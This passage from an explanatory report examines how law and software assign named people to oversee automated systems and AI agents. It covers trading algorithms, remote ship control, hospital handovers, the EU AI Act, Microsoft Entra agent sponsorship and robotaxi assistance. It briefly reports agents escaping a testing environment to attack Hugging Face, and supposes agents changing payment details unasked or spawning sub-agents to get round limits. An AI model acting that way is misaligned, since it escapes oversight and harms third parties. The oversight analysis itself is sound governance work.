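A company could reasonably hold the legal role if it also had to record which employee was responsible for each vehicle at each moment. Bitkom's proposal is compatible with this, since it calls for clearly assigned operational roles. But its suggested change to the appointment rule would only add "or legal" to "natural person", which alone would not oblige a company to keep such a record. Parliament amended the regulation in May 2026 and kept the requirement for a natural person.

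### The trader in charge of an algorithm

A faulty trading program can do great damage before anyone works out what it is doing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described one such failure in its 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. Over several days from 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old function. Before the market opened on 1 August, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

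When trading began, the eighth server sent out a flood of unintended orders. Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Its staff had the power to intervene but did not yet understand the problem, and they made it worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires the trader in charge of each algorithm or trading strategy to monitor it in real time while the firm is sending orders. A risk-control function that does not report to that trader and can challenge the trader's decisions must also monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and those monitoring must respond in good time and take corrective action where necessary.

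Requiring both a trader and a risk controller to monitor an algorithm brings some risk of social loafing, but their jobs are different. The trader knows what the strategy should be doing, while the risk controller has less reason to excuse unusual behavior that makes money. The rules do not specify who should act first when both receive an alert, but a firm can decide this itself, for instance by giving the trader 30 seconds to respond before the risk controller stops the algorithm.

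The regulation requires firms to employ enough people who understand the algorithms, how to monitor and test them, the trading strategies and the firm's legal duties, but it does not prescribe an exam or a degree. The firm must also have a *kill functionality*, the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. Compliance staff must always be able to contact the people who can use it. To cancel orders selectively, the firm must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, trading desk or client.

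For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. High-frequency traders must also keep records of their orders for five years. An investigator can therefore find out who approved a change as well as who was watching when it went wrong.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission's oversight. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to make one or more suitably registered supervisors responsible for each registered employee, rather than for each algorithm. The firm must record the supervisors' names and the dates each served, and keep that record for at least three years. Supervisors generally may not oversee their own work or report to someone they supervise.

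FINRA Rule 1220 requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares and certain related securities to register as a securities trader. Anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day must also register. Candidates normally have to pass a general securities exam and a specialist one. FINRA explained in Regulatory Notice 16-21 that it wanted each firm to have someone who understands both the strategy and its technical implementation well enough to judge whether the algorithm complies with the rules. It did not expect every programmer on a project to register.

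Under the EU rules, investigators can trace a failed algorithm to the trader who was in charge of it. Under FINRA's rules, they can trace it to the registered designer and that person's supervisor. This is useful if the mistake was in the design, but they can't tell from it who was watching the program when it failed. A firm that wants to be able to identify all of these people has to keep both kinds of list.

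### How a handover works

If only one person is in charge at a time, there must be a definite way to hand over to the next. Two people can watch the same ship, and some overlap is useful, as it is for lifeguards. But they cannot both steer it, because one may turn left while the other turns right. The shipping code therefore bars control from two places at once. During a transfer, the ship and the centre should both show where control lies, and the ship should never be uncontrolled.

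If Lind is due to relieve Osei at six, the handover has to begin earlier. The code calls for enough time, resources and procedures for a new master to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. It doesn't specify how many minutes this should take, and a single figure would not suit every handover. Lind may need ten minutes in mid-ocean on a ship she commanded yesterday, but an hour on an unfamiliar ship approaching a busy port.

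Osei first tells Lind the ship's present state, including its position, speed, nearby traffic and any faulty equipment. Osei then covers unfinished matters, such as an alert that an engineer is still investigating. Osei should also mention what might happen during Lind's shift and what to do about it. For example, fog may close in around nine, and if visibility drops below a mile, the ship should slow down.

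Lind then checks the information independently. Under the STCW rules for relieving a watch on a crewed ship, incoming officers must check for themselves such things as the ship's position, course and speed. At night they may not take over until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. Governments that apply the new code may extend the STCW watchkeeping rules to remote centres. There, the equivalent of adjusting to the dark might be watching the live displays for a few minutes, because a summary Osei wrote at half past five may be out of date.

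Acceptance has to be explicit. Pilots commonly use three short statements when they swap the controls of an aircraft. The pilot handing over says that the other has the controls, the other confirms it, and the first repeats the statement. Lind could likewise state that she has command of the Alma and name the open alert, and Osei could confirm it. The software should then change the name and record the time. Clicking "accept" is quicker, but it does not show that Lind has understood anything.

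Osei is responsible until Lind accepts, even if Lind is already sitting at the desk. STCW has a similar rule for when a master walks onto the bridge. The officer on watch is still responsible until the master specifically says otherwise and both of them understand it. This approach would settle whether Hana or Paul is responsible for the alert that arrived at 4:58. The alert is Hana's until Paul accepts the agents, and then it becomes his if she listed it among the unfinished matters. If she left it out, the software could block the handover until one of them claimed it.

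Sometimes the handover should wait. Under STCW, an officer who is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard must finish before being relieved. An officer must also refuse to hand over to someone who seems unfit for duty, and must tell the master. But if Lind is ill, Osei cannot safely stay on for a second night, so the centre needs someone in reserve. A company whose engineer has left for good must similarly find a new owner for that engineer's AI agents.

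If the outgoing overseer collapses before handing over, what happens next depends largely on whether the system can wait. A German shuttle can stop at the roadside, although that may block traffic. A ship in mid-ocean can enter what the code calls a fallback state, a condition planned in advance to keep the ship from causing harm until normal operation resumes. A trading firm can cancel its open orders, but it still owns whatever the algorithm has already bought, and the price may fall while a new trader studies the position. Agent 17 is an easier case because the company can hold its payments until somebody accepts responsibility for it.

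### The hospital handover study

The best-known evidence on how to hand over comes from hospitals, where doctors hand their patients to the next doctor at the end of each shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied a method called I-PASS in the children's departments of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any misunderstanding.

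The researchers counted errors in 10,740 admissions during the six months before the hospitals introduced the programme and the six months after. Nurses searched records and incident reports for possible errors. Doctors then classified them without knowing which period they came from.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
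| Harm that could not have been prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Unpreventable harm fell only slightly, which could easily be chance. This pattern counts against some other explanations, such as the later patients being healthier, because unpreventable harm should then probably have fallen too. Spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement did not come from doctors talking for longer.

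The study had no separate control group, so other changes over the same months could have contributed to the fall in errors. The hospitals started at different times, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation with feedback and a campaign to keep doctors using it, so the results cannot show how much any one step, including the restatement at the end, contributed.

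The study also did not test whether naming someone helps, because doctors were already handing their patients to particular colleagues before it began. It does suggest that a good deal of avoidable error can remain even when the next person is named, and that a more structured conversation can prevent some of it. A centre like Osei's or a team like Hana's could adopt the same five parts with few changes.

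This kind of handover may be harder with large numbers of agents. At two and a half minutes each, Hana could hand over ten agents in 25 minutes, but two hundred would take more than eight hours. With that many, she would have to discuss only the agents with open problems and let Paul read the state of the others from a screen. They would then not discuss an agent that was failing without triggering an alert.

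The outgoing doctor has also usually learned about the patients by treating them during the shift. Someone who has spent eight hours watching software work normally may have much less to tell. The software can supply a complete list of what each agent did. But it may have no record that Hana found one supplier's explanation odd on the phone and meant to call back, so Paul still needs to hear that from her.

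## Assigning people to AI systems in law and in software

German law requires every driverless shuttle to have a technical supervisor, and the shipping code allows each ship only one master at a time. The EU's AI Act covers far more kinds of system. It requires people to oversee *high-risk* AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but it mostly leaves each organisation to decide how those people divide the work.

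### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act distinguishes a system's *provider*, which develops it and puts it on the market, from its *deployer*, which uses it. Hana's invoice agents would probably not count as high-risk. Suppose instead that a company buys software to rank job applicants and asks three recruiters, Amira, Jonas and Petra, to oversee it. The company is the deployer.

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively for as long as it is in use. The provider can build in measures such as a stop button. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a recruiter read a sample of rejected applications every week.

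As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiters must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, watch for faults, and interpret its output. Interpreting a score of 62 might mean knowing whether the score predicts job performance or only measures similarity to past employees. The recruiters must also be able to override a ranking and to stop the software in a safe state, for example with applications on hold instead of rejected.

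The provider must also enable the people assigned to oversee the system to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since telling people they must verify an automated aid had no effect in Skitka's flying task.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Its second paragraph requires the company to assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If Jonas has taken the vendor's course but needs his director's permission to move an applicant up the list, the company has given him training but not the necessary authority.

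The company must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. These duties belong to the company as a whole, and Article 26 doesn't specify which employee decides on a suspension. The company should settle that in advance, in case Amira finds a problem when the director can't be reached.

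### One overseer or several

Both articles refer to "natural persons" in the plural. Neither requires the company to assign one person to each system or shift, or to record the names of those assigned. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A company that trains all three recruiters, lets each of them override rankings and tells them all to monitor the software has arguably complied. If the software begins to mark down applicants who took time off to raise children, each recruiter may assume that one of the others has reported it.

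There is a case for a stricter reading. A company can't easily assign a task to natural persons without knowing who they are, and "the HR department" is not a natural person. Article 14 also calls for effective oversight, and an inspector could reasonably find that oversight is ineffective if everyone leaves it to someone else. These arguments support identifying the overseers more strongly than they support having only one, since the company could list Amira, Jonas and Petra.

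Article 12 of the Act also counts against reading a naming rule into Article 26. It requires systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features to be able to log who verified each result. The drafters asked for a record of individuals for this one kind of system, which suggests that they would have asked for one in Article 26 if they had wanted it there. A court might still read more into the general rule, but a company that wants one name for each system should adopt that policy itself rather than assume the Act requires it.

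The looser wording has some advantages. As with Bitkom's vehicle fleets, no single person can watch software that runs day and night, and a strict rule might only lead companies to put a name on a form. The company can keep all three recruiters and still divide the work, for instance by giving Amira the engineering jobs, Jonas the sales jobs and Petra the rest.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed most of the high-risk rules, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The trade association Leaseurope says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the recruiters' software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The National Law Review gives medical devices and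 machinery as examples.

More detailed guidance may not settle how many people to name. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines, in particular on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25. That list includes Article 14 but not Article 26, although the Commission could cover both.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission recognises a standard, a system that follows it counts as meeting the design requirements the standard covers. Following prEN 18229-1 would then help the provider show compliance with Article 14, but it would not show that the recruiters' employer had assigned anyone to oversee the system. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guideline that covers Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

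### Two people to confirm one match

Article 14(5) of the Act requires at least two people to check each match made by remote biometric identification, which usually means comparing faces on camera with a database. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must verify and confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. For example, if a football club in a country where this is legal checks the crowd against a list of banned supporters, and the software reports a match, the club may not turn that person away on that basis until both checks are done.

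If each verifier wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. The rule also makes the club miss more people who really are banned. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%. In Cymek's inspection tasks, a second person reduced misses because only one of the pair had to find a fault. The club's verifiers must both confirm a match, so adding a second person reduces false accusations instead, which suits a rule meant to protect people from incorrect matches.

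This also changes what happens if each person leaves the job to the other. When everyone ignored the shared inbox, the payment went out. If both verifiers ignore a match, the man gets into the stadium, but a supporter matched by mistake comes to no harm. The greater danger is that the second verifier clicks "confirm" because the first one did. Suppose the second verifier approves half of the false matches the first has confirmed, instead of a tenth. The pair would then confirm 5% of all false matches instead of 1%.

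Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second may avoid this, since second checkers in Cymek's experiments kept up their effort when they could not see it. The word "separately" most naturally means that each person reaches their own judgement, but the article doesn't expressly forbid showing one the other's answer. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the two people to come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The recital also suggests that having the system log each verification automatically could be enough.

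Such a log can't show whether both people looked before they clicked. If the second confirmation always comes three seconds after the first, the club has good reason to doubt it. The club could hide the first answer until the second person has decided, but both may still make the same mistake if they see the same blurred picture of a lookalike. It would be better for one verifier to compare the images while the other checks the man's identity document at the gate.

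The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. If software wrongly matches a traveller at a border, the traveller could therefore have less protection under this article than a football supporter.

### Singapore and US federal agencies

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is written specifically for AI agents. It warns that accountability becomes diffuse when many people work on an agent at different stages, and suggests how an organisation could divide the responsibilities.

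In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders decide what agents may do, product teams build, test and monitor them, and cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and try to break in. Users follow the organisation's policies and report problems. Because the illustration assigns these duties to groups, Ines, Paul and Hana could be the product team responsible for monitoring agent 17 and still share one inbox, with no one person named as responsible for it.

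IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity, which may need to be tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. An identity tied to a department or another agent does not name a person. Suppose agent 17 starts a second agent to look up exchange rates, and the second agent's record lists agent 17 as its supervisor. An investigator would have to check agent 17's record to find a person, and would still not find one if that record listed the finance department. A company can prevent this by requiring every chain of supervisors to end with a named person.

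The framework is more precise about which actions should need approval. These include high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments, and unusual behaviour, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work. It also advises organisations to keep approval requests short, train the people who answer them and regularly audit whether this oversight works. An approval rule like this would have stopped agent 17 from changing the bank details by itself, but the company would still have to decide who receives the request.

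The framework is voluntary for organisations in Singapore. In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would lead the government to replace it with enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. In its written answer, the digital development ministry described the framework as guidance (MDDI, 2026).

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told each federal agency, in memorandum M-25-21, to designate a chief AI officer. It also set minimum practices for *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must train the operators of these systems and provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability.

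The chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular use, so an auditor can trace that decision to an official. This makes a named person responsible for the agency's whole AI programme and for each exception, but it doesn't require one overseer per system. If a benefits office has software that flags suspicious claims, the agency's chief AI officer cannot watch every flag, so the office still has to choose somebody to do it.

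### Bills that put the duty on companies

American bills introduced in 2026 focus on companies. They followed a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that its own agents had escaped a testing environment and carried out the attack. About 700 agents took part, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It could have taken investigators months to work out which employee was responsible for each agent, but the public knew which company was involved as soon as OpenAI reported it.

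On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators could be liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers could be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. That article and Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, both report that the liability could be criminal as well as civil. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop an operator or developer from committing such offences.

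Murphy said the bill would make heads of big AI companies develop AI responsibly or face prison. A conviction would require prosecutors to prove a case against a particular person, but the provisions MeriTalk describes don't require companies to name that person in advance. Hawley's plan would also cover users who deploy an agent recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Depending on how the bill defines an operator, that might include an employee like Paul as well as his employer.

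Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, a House proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Some contracts instead shift responsibility to customers. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), from the law firm Dickinson Wright, notes that one large provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can decide whether the provider or the customer ultimately pays, but it generally can't stop a prosecutor or an injured outsider from pursuing the provider.

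Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but a liable company may still rely on a shared inbox that no particular person is responsible for checking. It may appoint overseers to show that it took reasonable precautions, or it may buy insurance and change nothing. A law could also require companies to record who is responsible for each agent at any given time.

### How Microsoft records who is responsible

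Many companies will keep that record in software they already use to manage employees' accounts. One such product is Microsoft Entra, whose Agent ID feature gives AI agents their own identities, which they use to sign in to other programs much as employees use their accounts. Three kinds of people or groups can have a formal relationship with an agent, each with different powers.

| Role | Who can hold it | Needed at creation? | Main powers |
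|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | People or groups | Yes | Disable the agent's identity or delete it reversibly, change its sponsors, request access for it |
| Owner | People or other software | No | Change its settings and credentials, re-enable it, delete it permanently, add owners and sponsors |
| Manager | Individual people | No | Request access for the agent's user account, if it has one |

The sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should keep running. The owner does the technical work. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* presents this division as a way to separate business accountability from administration. The division also limits the damage if somebody steals a sponsor's password, because the thief could switch the agent off but could not change its credentials.

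In a security incident, a sponsor may have to judge whether an agent's behaviour is expected, but the role doesn't involve watching the agent day to day. The company has to decide separately who receives the alerts.

A sponsor need not be one person, either. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, up to five of which can be groups, and every member of a group has a sponsor's powers. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that the record must quickly show who is responsible for an agent. If the record names a group of 40 people, Hana's manager would still have trouble finding out who that is.

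Suppose Paul creates agent 17 in August 2026 with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. According to the software consultancy Simform, every new agent built there since July has received an Entra identity at creation, even if nobody publishes it. Paul becomes the sponsor by default because he made the agent. The team's own list assigns agent 17 to Hana, so the two records contain different names. Hana cannot disable the agent in Entra unless somebody makes her a sponsor, an owner or an administrator.

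At first, agent 17 only matches invoices to orders. In October, the purchasing department wants it to update suppliers' bank details as well. Paul can request an *access package*, a bundle of permissions, and give a business reason for it. Under Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the access lapses unless the sponsor asks for an extension, so Paul will eventually have to consider whether the agent still needs it.

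Microsoft requires a sponsor when the agent is created, but its rules for the role don't call for a new one when the agent's job changes. Paul is the sponsor only because he built a tool for matching invoices, and the job now needs someone who understands payment fraud. The company could add its own rule that somebody in finance must accept the sponsorship whenever the agent gets a new permission to change payments.

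If agent 17 then starts changing details without being asked, Paul can disable it but cannot switch it back on. Microsoft's documentation listed enabling agents among the sponsor's powers until a change in September, recorded in *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026). A second person must now be involved before a disabled agent runs again, so after a false alarm, suppliers must wait for an owner or an administrator to restore it. Owners are optional, so agent 17 may not have one.

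### When the sponsor leaves

Paul resigns in December. Microsoft's pages give different accounts of what happens to his sponsorship. According to its guides to assigning sponsors and managing agent identities, Entra automatically transfers it to his manager. *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks* describes the transfer as one task in a *lifecycle workflow*, a series of steps that can run when an employee moves or leaves. The task replaces the employee with their manager as a sponsor. An administrator has to set up the workflow, and the task works only if the directory lists a manager for that employee.

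Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* gives yet another version, in which sponsorship passes to the manager even without a workflow, but nobody tells the manager. Simform concludes that the transfer happens only through the workflow. It gives the example of a finance manager who leaves but remains the sponsor of an agent she built, because nobody created a workflow or because her manager's name was missing from the directory. Simform sells help with such problems and so has a reason to emphasise them, but Microsoft's pages do conflict. A company could check what happens by making a test account the sponsor of a test agent, disabling the account and looking at the record the next day.

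If Simform is right, the record for agent 17 still lists Paul, and nobody answers his email. If the transfer happens automatically but without notifying anyone, the record lists Paul's manager, Ruth, who has never heard of agent 17. The second problem may be harder to find, because an auditor who checks the record will see the name of a current employee.

A workflow can email Ruth when Paul leaves. Microsoft's sample message tells the manager that they have taken over the employee's sponsorships. But the task, as Microsoft documents it, sends the message without waiting for Ruth to accept. Captain Osei, by contrast, would stay in command until Captain Lind confirmed that she had taken over. A company could apply the same principle by pausing agent 17's payments until Ruth accepts the sponsorship and someone explains to her what the agent does.

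Microsoft calls an agent orphaned when its original owner leaves or changes roles, since nobody then manages its settings and compliance requirements. A role change may be easier to miss than a departure, because the person still works for the company and the account still functions.

Microsoft says administrators can reassign such agents in the Microsoft 365 admin centre only if they were built with Copilot Studio or a simpler tool called Agent Builder. The new owner gains access to files that the previous owner uploaded, but those files may not include Paul's reason for telling agent 17 to treat one supplier differently.

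Other tools help companies find these agents. Rencore's governance software counts how many of an agent's owners have disabled accounts. This catches records that look complete because the owner field has a name in it, but it would miss an owner who has moved to another team.

In a Microsoft (2026) online discussion in May, an employee said organisations could ask sponsors to confirm periodically that they still needed their agents, but only manually. Microsoft has since released preview versions of automatic policies, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a website that tracks changes to the documentation. One policy notifies owners after an agent has been inactive for 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This policy removes forgotten drafts, but it would never affect agent 17, which works every day.

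Another policy lets a company require periodic reconfirmation or a minimum number of sponsors, with a grace period before it acts. Reconfirmation suits agent 17 better. If Paul's name is still on the record when the request arrives, nobody will answer, and the company can disable the agent. Reconfirmation would help less if Ruth clicked "confirm" without knowing what she was confirming, so the request should state the agent's purpose and current permissions.

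### Tracing an agent's authority to a person

Entra's record is useful inside the company, but a supplier's bank that receives a request from agent 17 also needs to know whether anybody authorised it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, so that people dealing with a copy can find out relevant facts about it. If each action carried an identifier, the bank could also report a problem with agent 17 in particular, rather than with an unidentified agent at the company.

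An identifier alone does not prove that a person gave permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes adding that proof to existing sign-in standards through three digital credentials. The first identifies Hana, the second identifies agent 17, and the third is a signed statement that Hana has authorised agent 17 to act for her within certain limits and for a certain time. When agent 17 asks the bank to confirm an account number, the bank can check the signatures, see whether the request is within the limits and refuse it if the authorisation has expired.

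Delegation gets more complicated when one agent serves several people or starts other agents. IMDA's framework notes that today's systems have trouble with both. It recommends that people not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. The same principle should apply when agent 17 starts another agent. Otherwise, if agent 17 may only read suppliers' records, it could get around that limit by starting an agent that can edit them.

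Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a separate bill from Hawley and Murphy's similarly named one, would help outsiders decide which agents to trust. It would create a list of agent software providers that people could use to establish human ownership of their agents on social media and other platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The Federal Trade Commission would run the registry.

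Traceable delegation shows who gave permission, but that person may no longer be watching. For example, Hana can authorise agent 17 until midnight, then go home at five. A company can reduce this risk by making each authorisation expire when the overseer's shift ends, so that Ines has to issue a new one when she takes over from Hana.

### How many organisations can name someone

Reliable figures on this are scarce. Enterprise DNA reports that only 7% of organisations have a named person formally accountable for how their AI agents behave. It gives no sample size and doesn't make clear where the figure comes from. The two figures before it are from a 2026 survey by Gravitee, and one of them is that only 24% of organisations can fully see which of their agents communicate with each other. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits when companies worry about losing track of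 them.

The wording of such a question also affects the answer. A company with one executive who answers for all its agents could say yes even if nobody knows who handles a particular agent, while a company with a different sponsor for every agent could say no because it has no such executive. A company that uses Entra might have a sponsor on record for every agent even though half of those sponsors have forgotten that their agents exist.

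A company could get a better figure from its own records. It could pick 50 agents at random and call the person listed as responsible for each. An agent would pass if the record led to one current employee who knew the agent was theirs and could say what it was for. If 30 passed, the company could estimate that about 60% of its agents had a working assignment, give or take roughly 14 percentage points. The check would also show whether most failures involved departed employees, groups or managers like Ruth, which need different remedies.

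## How many systems one person can supervise

Suppose the company calls the person responsible for each of its 50 sampled agents, and Hana answers every call. The record is accurate, but she may not have time to supervise all 50. Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number *fan-out*. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level (the neglect time) and how long a person then needs to put it right (the interaction time):

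systems per person = (neglect time / interaction time) + 1

If Hana can leave each agent alone for 55 minutes and then needs five minutes to deal with it, she can supervise 12 agents. During the 55 minutes that one agent runs by itself, she has time to deal with the 11 others, because 55 / 5 = 11.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, used a version of this estimate to choose its fleet sizes. In pilot tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about five seconds each. The rest were route changes, which took about 51 seconds, and periods of manual control, which took about 38. Depending on the mix of route changes and manual control, the average interaction took between 22 and 28 seconds. Dividing 263 by these figures gives between 9 and 12 drones. This version has no "+ 1" because the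 263 seconds already cover the whole cycle from one interaction to the next.

These numbers are upper limits. Hana could handle twelve agents only if each needed her just as she finished with the one before, and they would fill her whole hour. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Eight agents would keep Hana busy for 67% of the hour.

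### Why the real number is lower

An agent that needs help may have to wait because Hana is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If Hana's agents wait five minutes on average, her limit falls from 12 to 55 / (5 + 5) + 1, or 6.5.

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mostly because operators had lost track of what was happening. The reduction was still 36% with greater automation, when operators only had to manage exceptions and queues should have been short.

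Interactions also take longer when there are more systems. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and remembering what each one was doing is harder when their situations vary more. If Hana needs an extra minute each time she switches between agents, her original limit of 12 drops to about 10, even with no waiting.

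People don't always leave a system alone for as long as they could. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run before getting stuck, but users often stepped in sooner because they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get round an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can run from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In its experiment, the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle. If Hana checks every agent after ten minutes because she doesn't trust it to run for 55, she can manage only three agents.

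These estimates all use averages, but several systems can fail at once. If a shared database goes down and stops ten agents, Hana needs 50 minutes to deal with them all, and the last agent waits 45 minutes before she starts on it. In Wuhan, China, more than 100 robotaxis stopped because of what police called a system malfunction, leaving some passengers in fast-moving traffic, according to The Independent's *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026).

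### Waymo's 70 assistants

In February 2026, Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. But according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the assistants do not watch the vehicles continuously. When a car needs advice, it sends a question to an assistant, and it can use or reject the answer. The 70 include an emergency team that handles the aftermath of collisions.

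This arrangement lets one person supervise many more cars than continuous watching would, but it depends on the cars detecting when they need help. If a car misreads a road sign without registering any uncertainty, it won't send a question.

Whether 70 assistants are enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes. If every vehicle made one request an hour and each took a minute, the assistants would have 3,000 minutes of work an hour and 4,200 minutes to do it in, so they would be busy 71% of the time. If each request took two minutes, they could not keep up. If each vehicle made a one-minute request only once every four hours, they would be busy 18% of the time. Waymo has not disclosed the real rate, so outsiders can't tell whether one assistant for 43 vehicles is generous or barely enough.

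A team that keeps up on a normal day can fall behind quickly. If the one-minute requests in this example doubled to two per vehicle per hour, 100 would arrive each minute and the assistants could answer only 70. After ten minutes, 300 requests would be waiting, and assistants would take more than four minutes to get to a new one.

Waymo's assistants faced a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the requests created a backlog and that delayed answers contributed to congestion in some cases. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles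 got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told city officials that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. More staff would have helped, but a company could also reduce requests by taking cars off the road as soon as the backlog starts to grow.

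### What Senator Markey found

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) about their remote assistants. All seven refused to disclose how often the assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Markey's office.

Their other answers show that a remote assistant's job can differ greatly between companies. Tesla's assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, while those at the other companies generally only give advice. One person cannot safely steer two cars at once, so a ratio of cars to assistants that suits Waymo might be dangerous at Tesla. Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. They make up half of its remote assistance workforce and need a local driving licence, but not an American one.

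The average one-way delay in sending information between car and assistant also varied among the companies, with reported figures from about 100 milliseconds to at least 300. May Mobility reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds, in which a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about seven metres. Aurora and Tesla gave neither average nor worst-case figures.

Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a case in Markey's report casts doubt on this. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The report raises the possibility that the assistant lacked an American licence or received outdated information, but it does not establish either. If Waymo had judged the assistant only on response time, this answer could have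 counted as a success.

On 31 March, Senator Markey's office announced that he had asked the US road safety regulator to investigate. The office said he was also preparing legislation that would cover assistants' qualifications, location and connection delays, and set reporting requirements for companies.

### China's limit for driverless taxis

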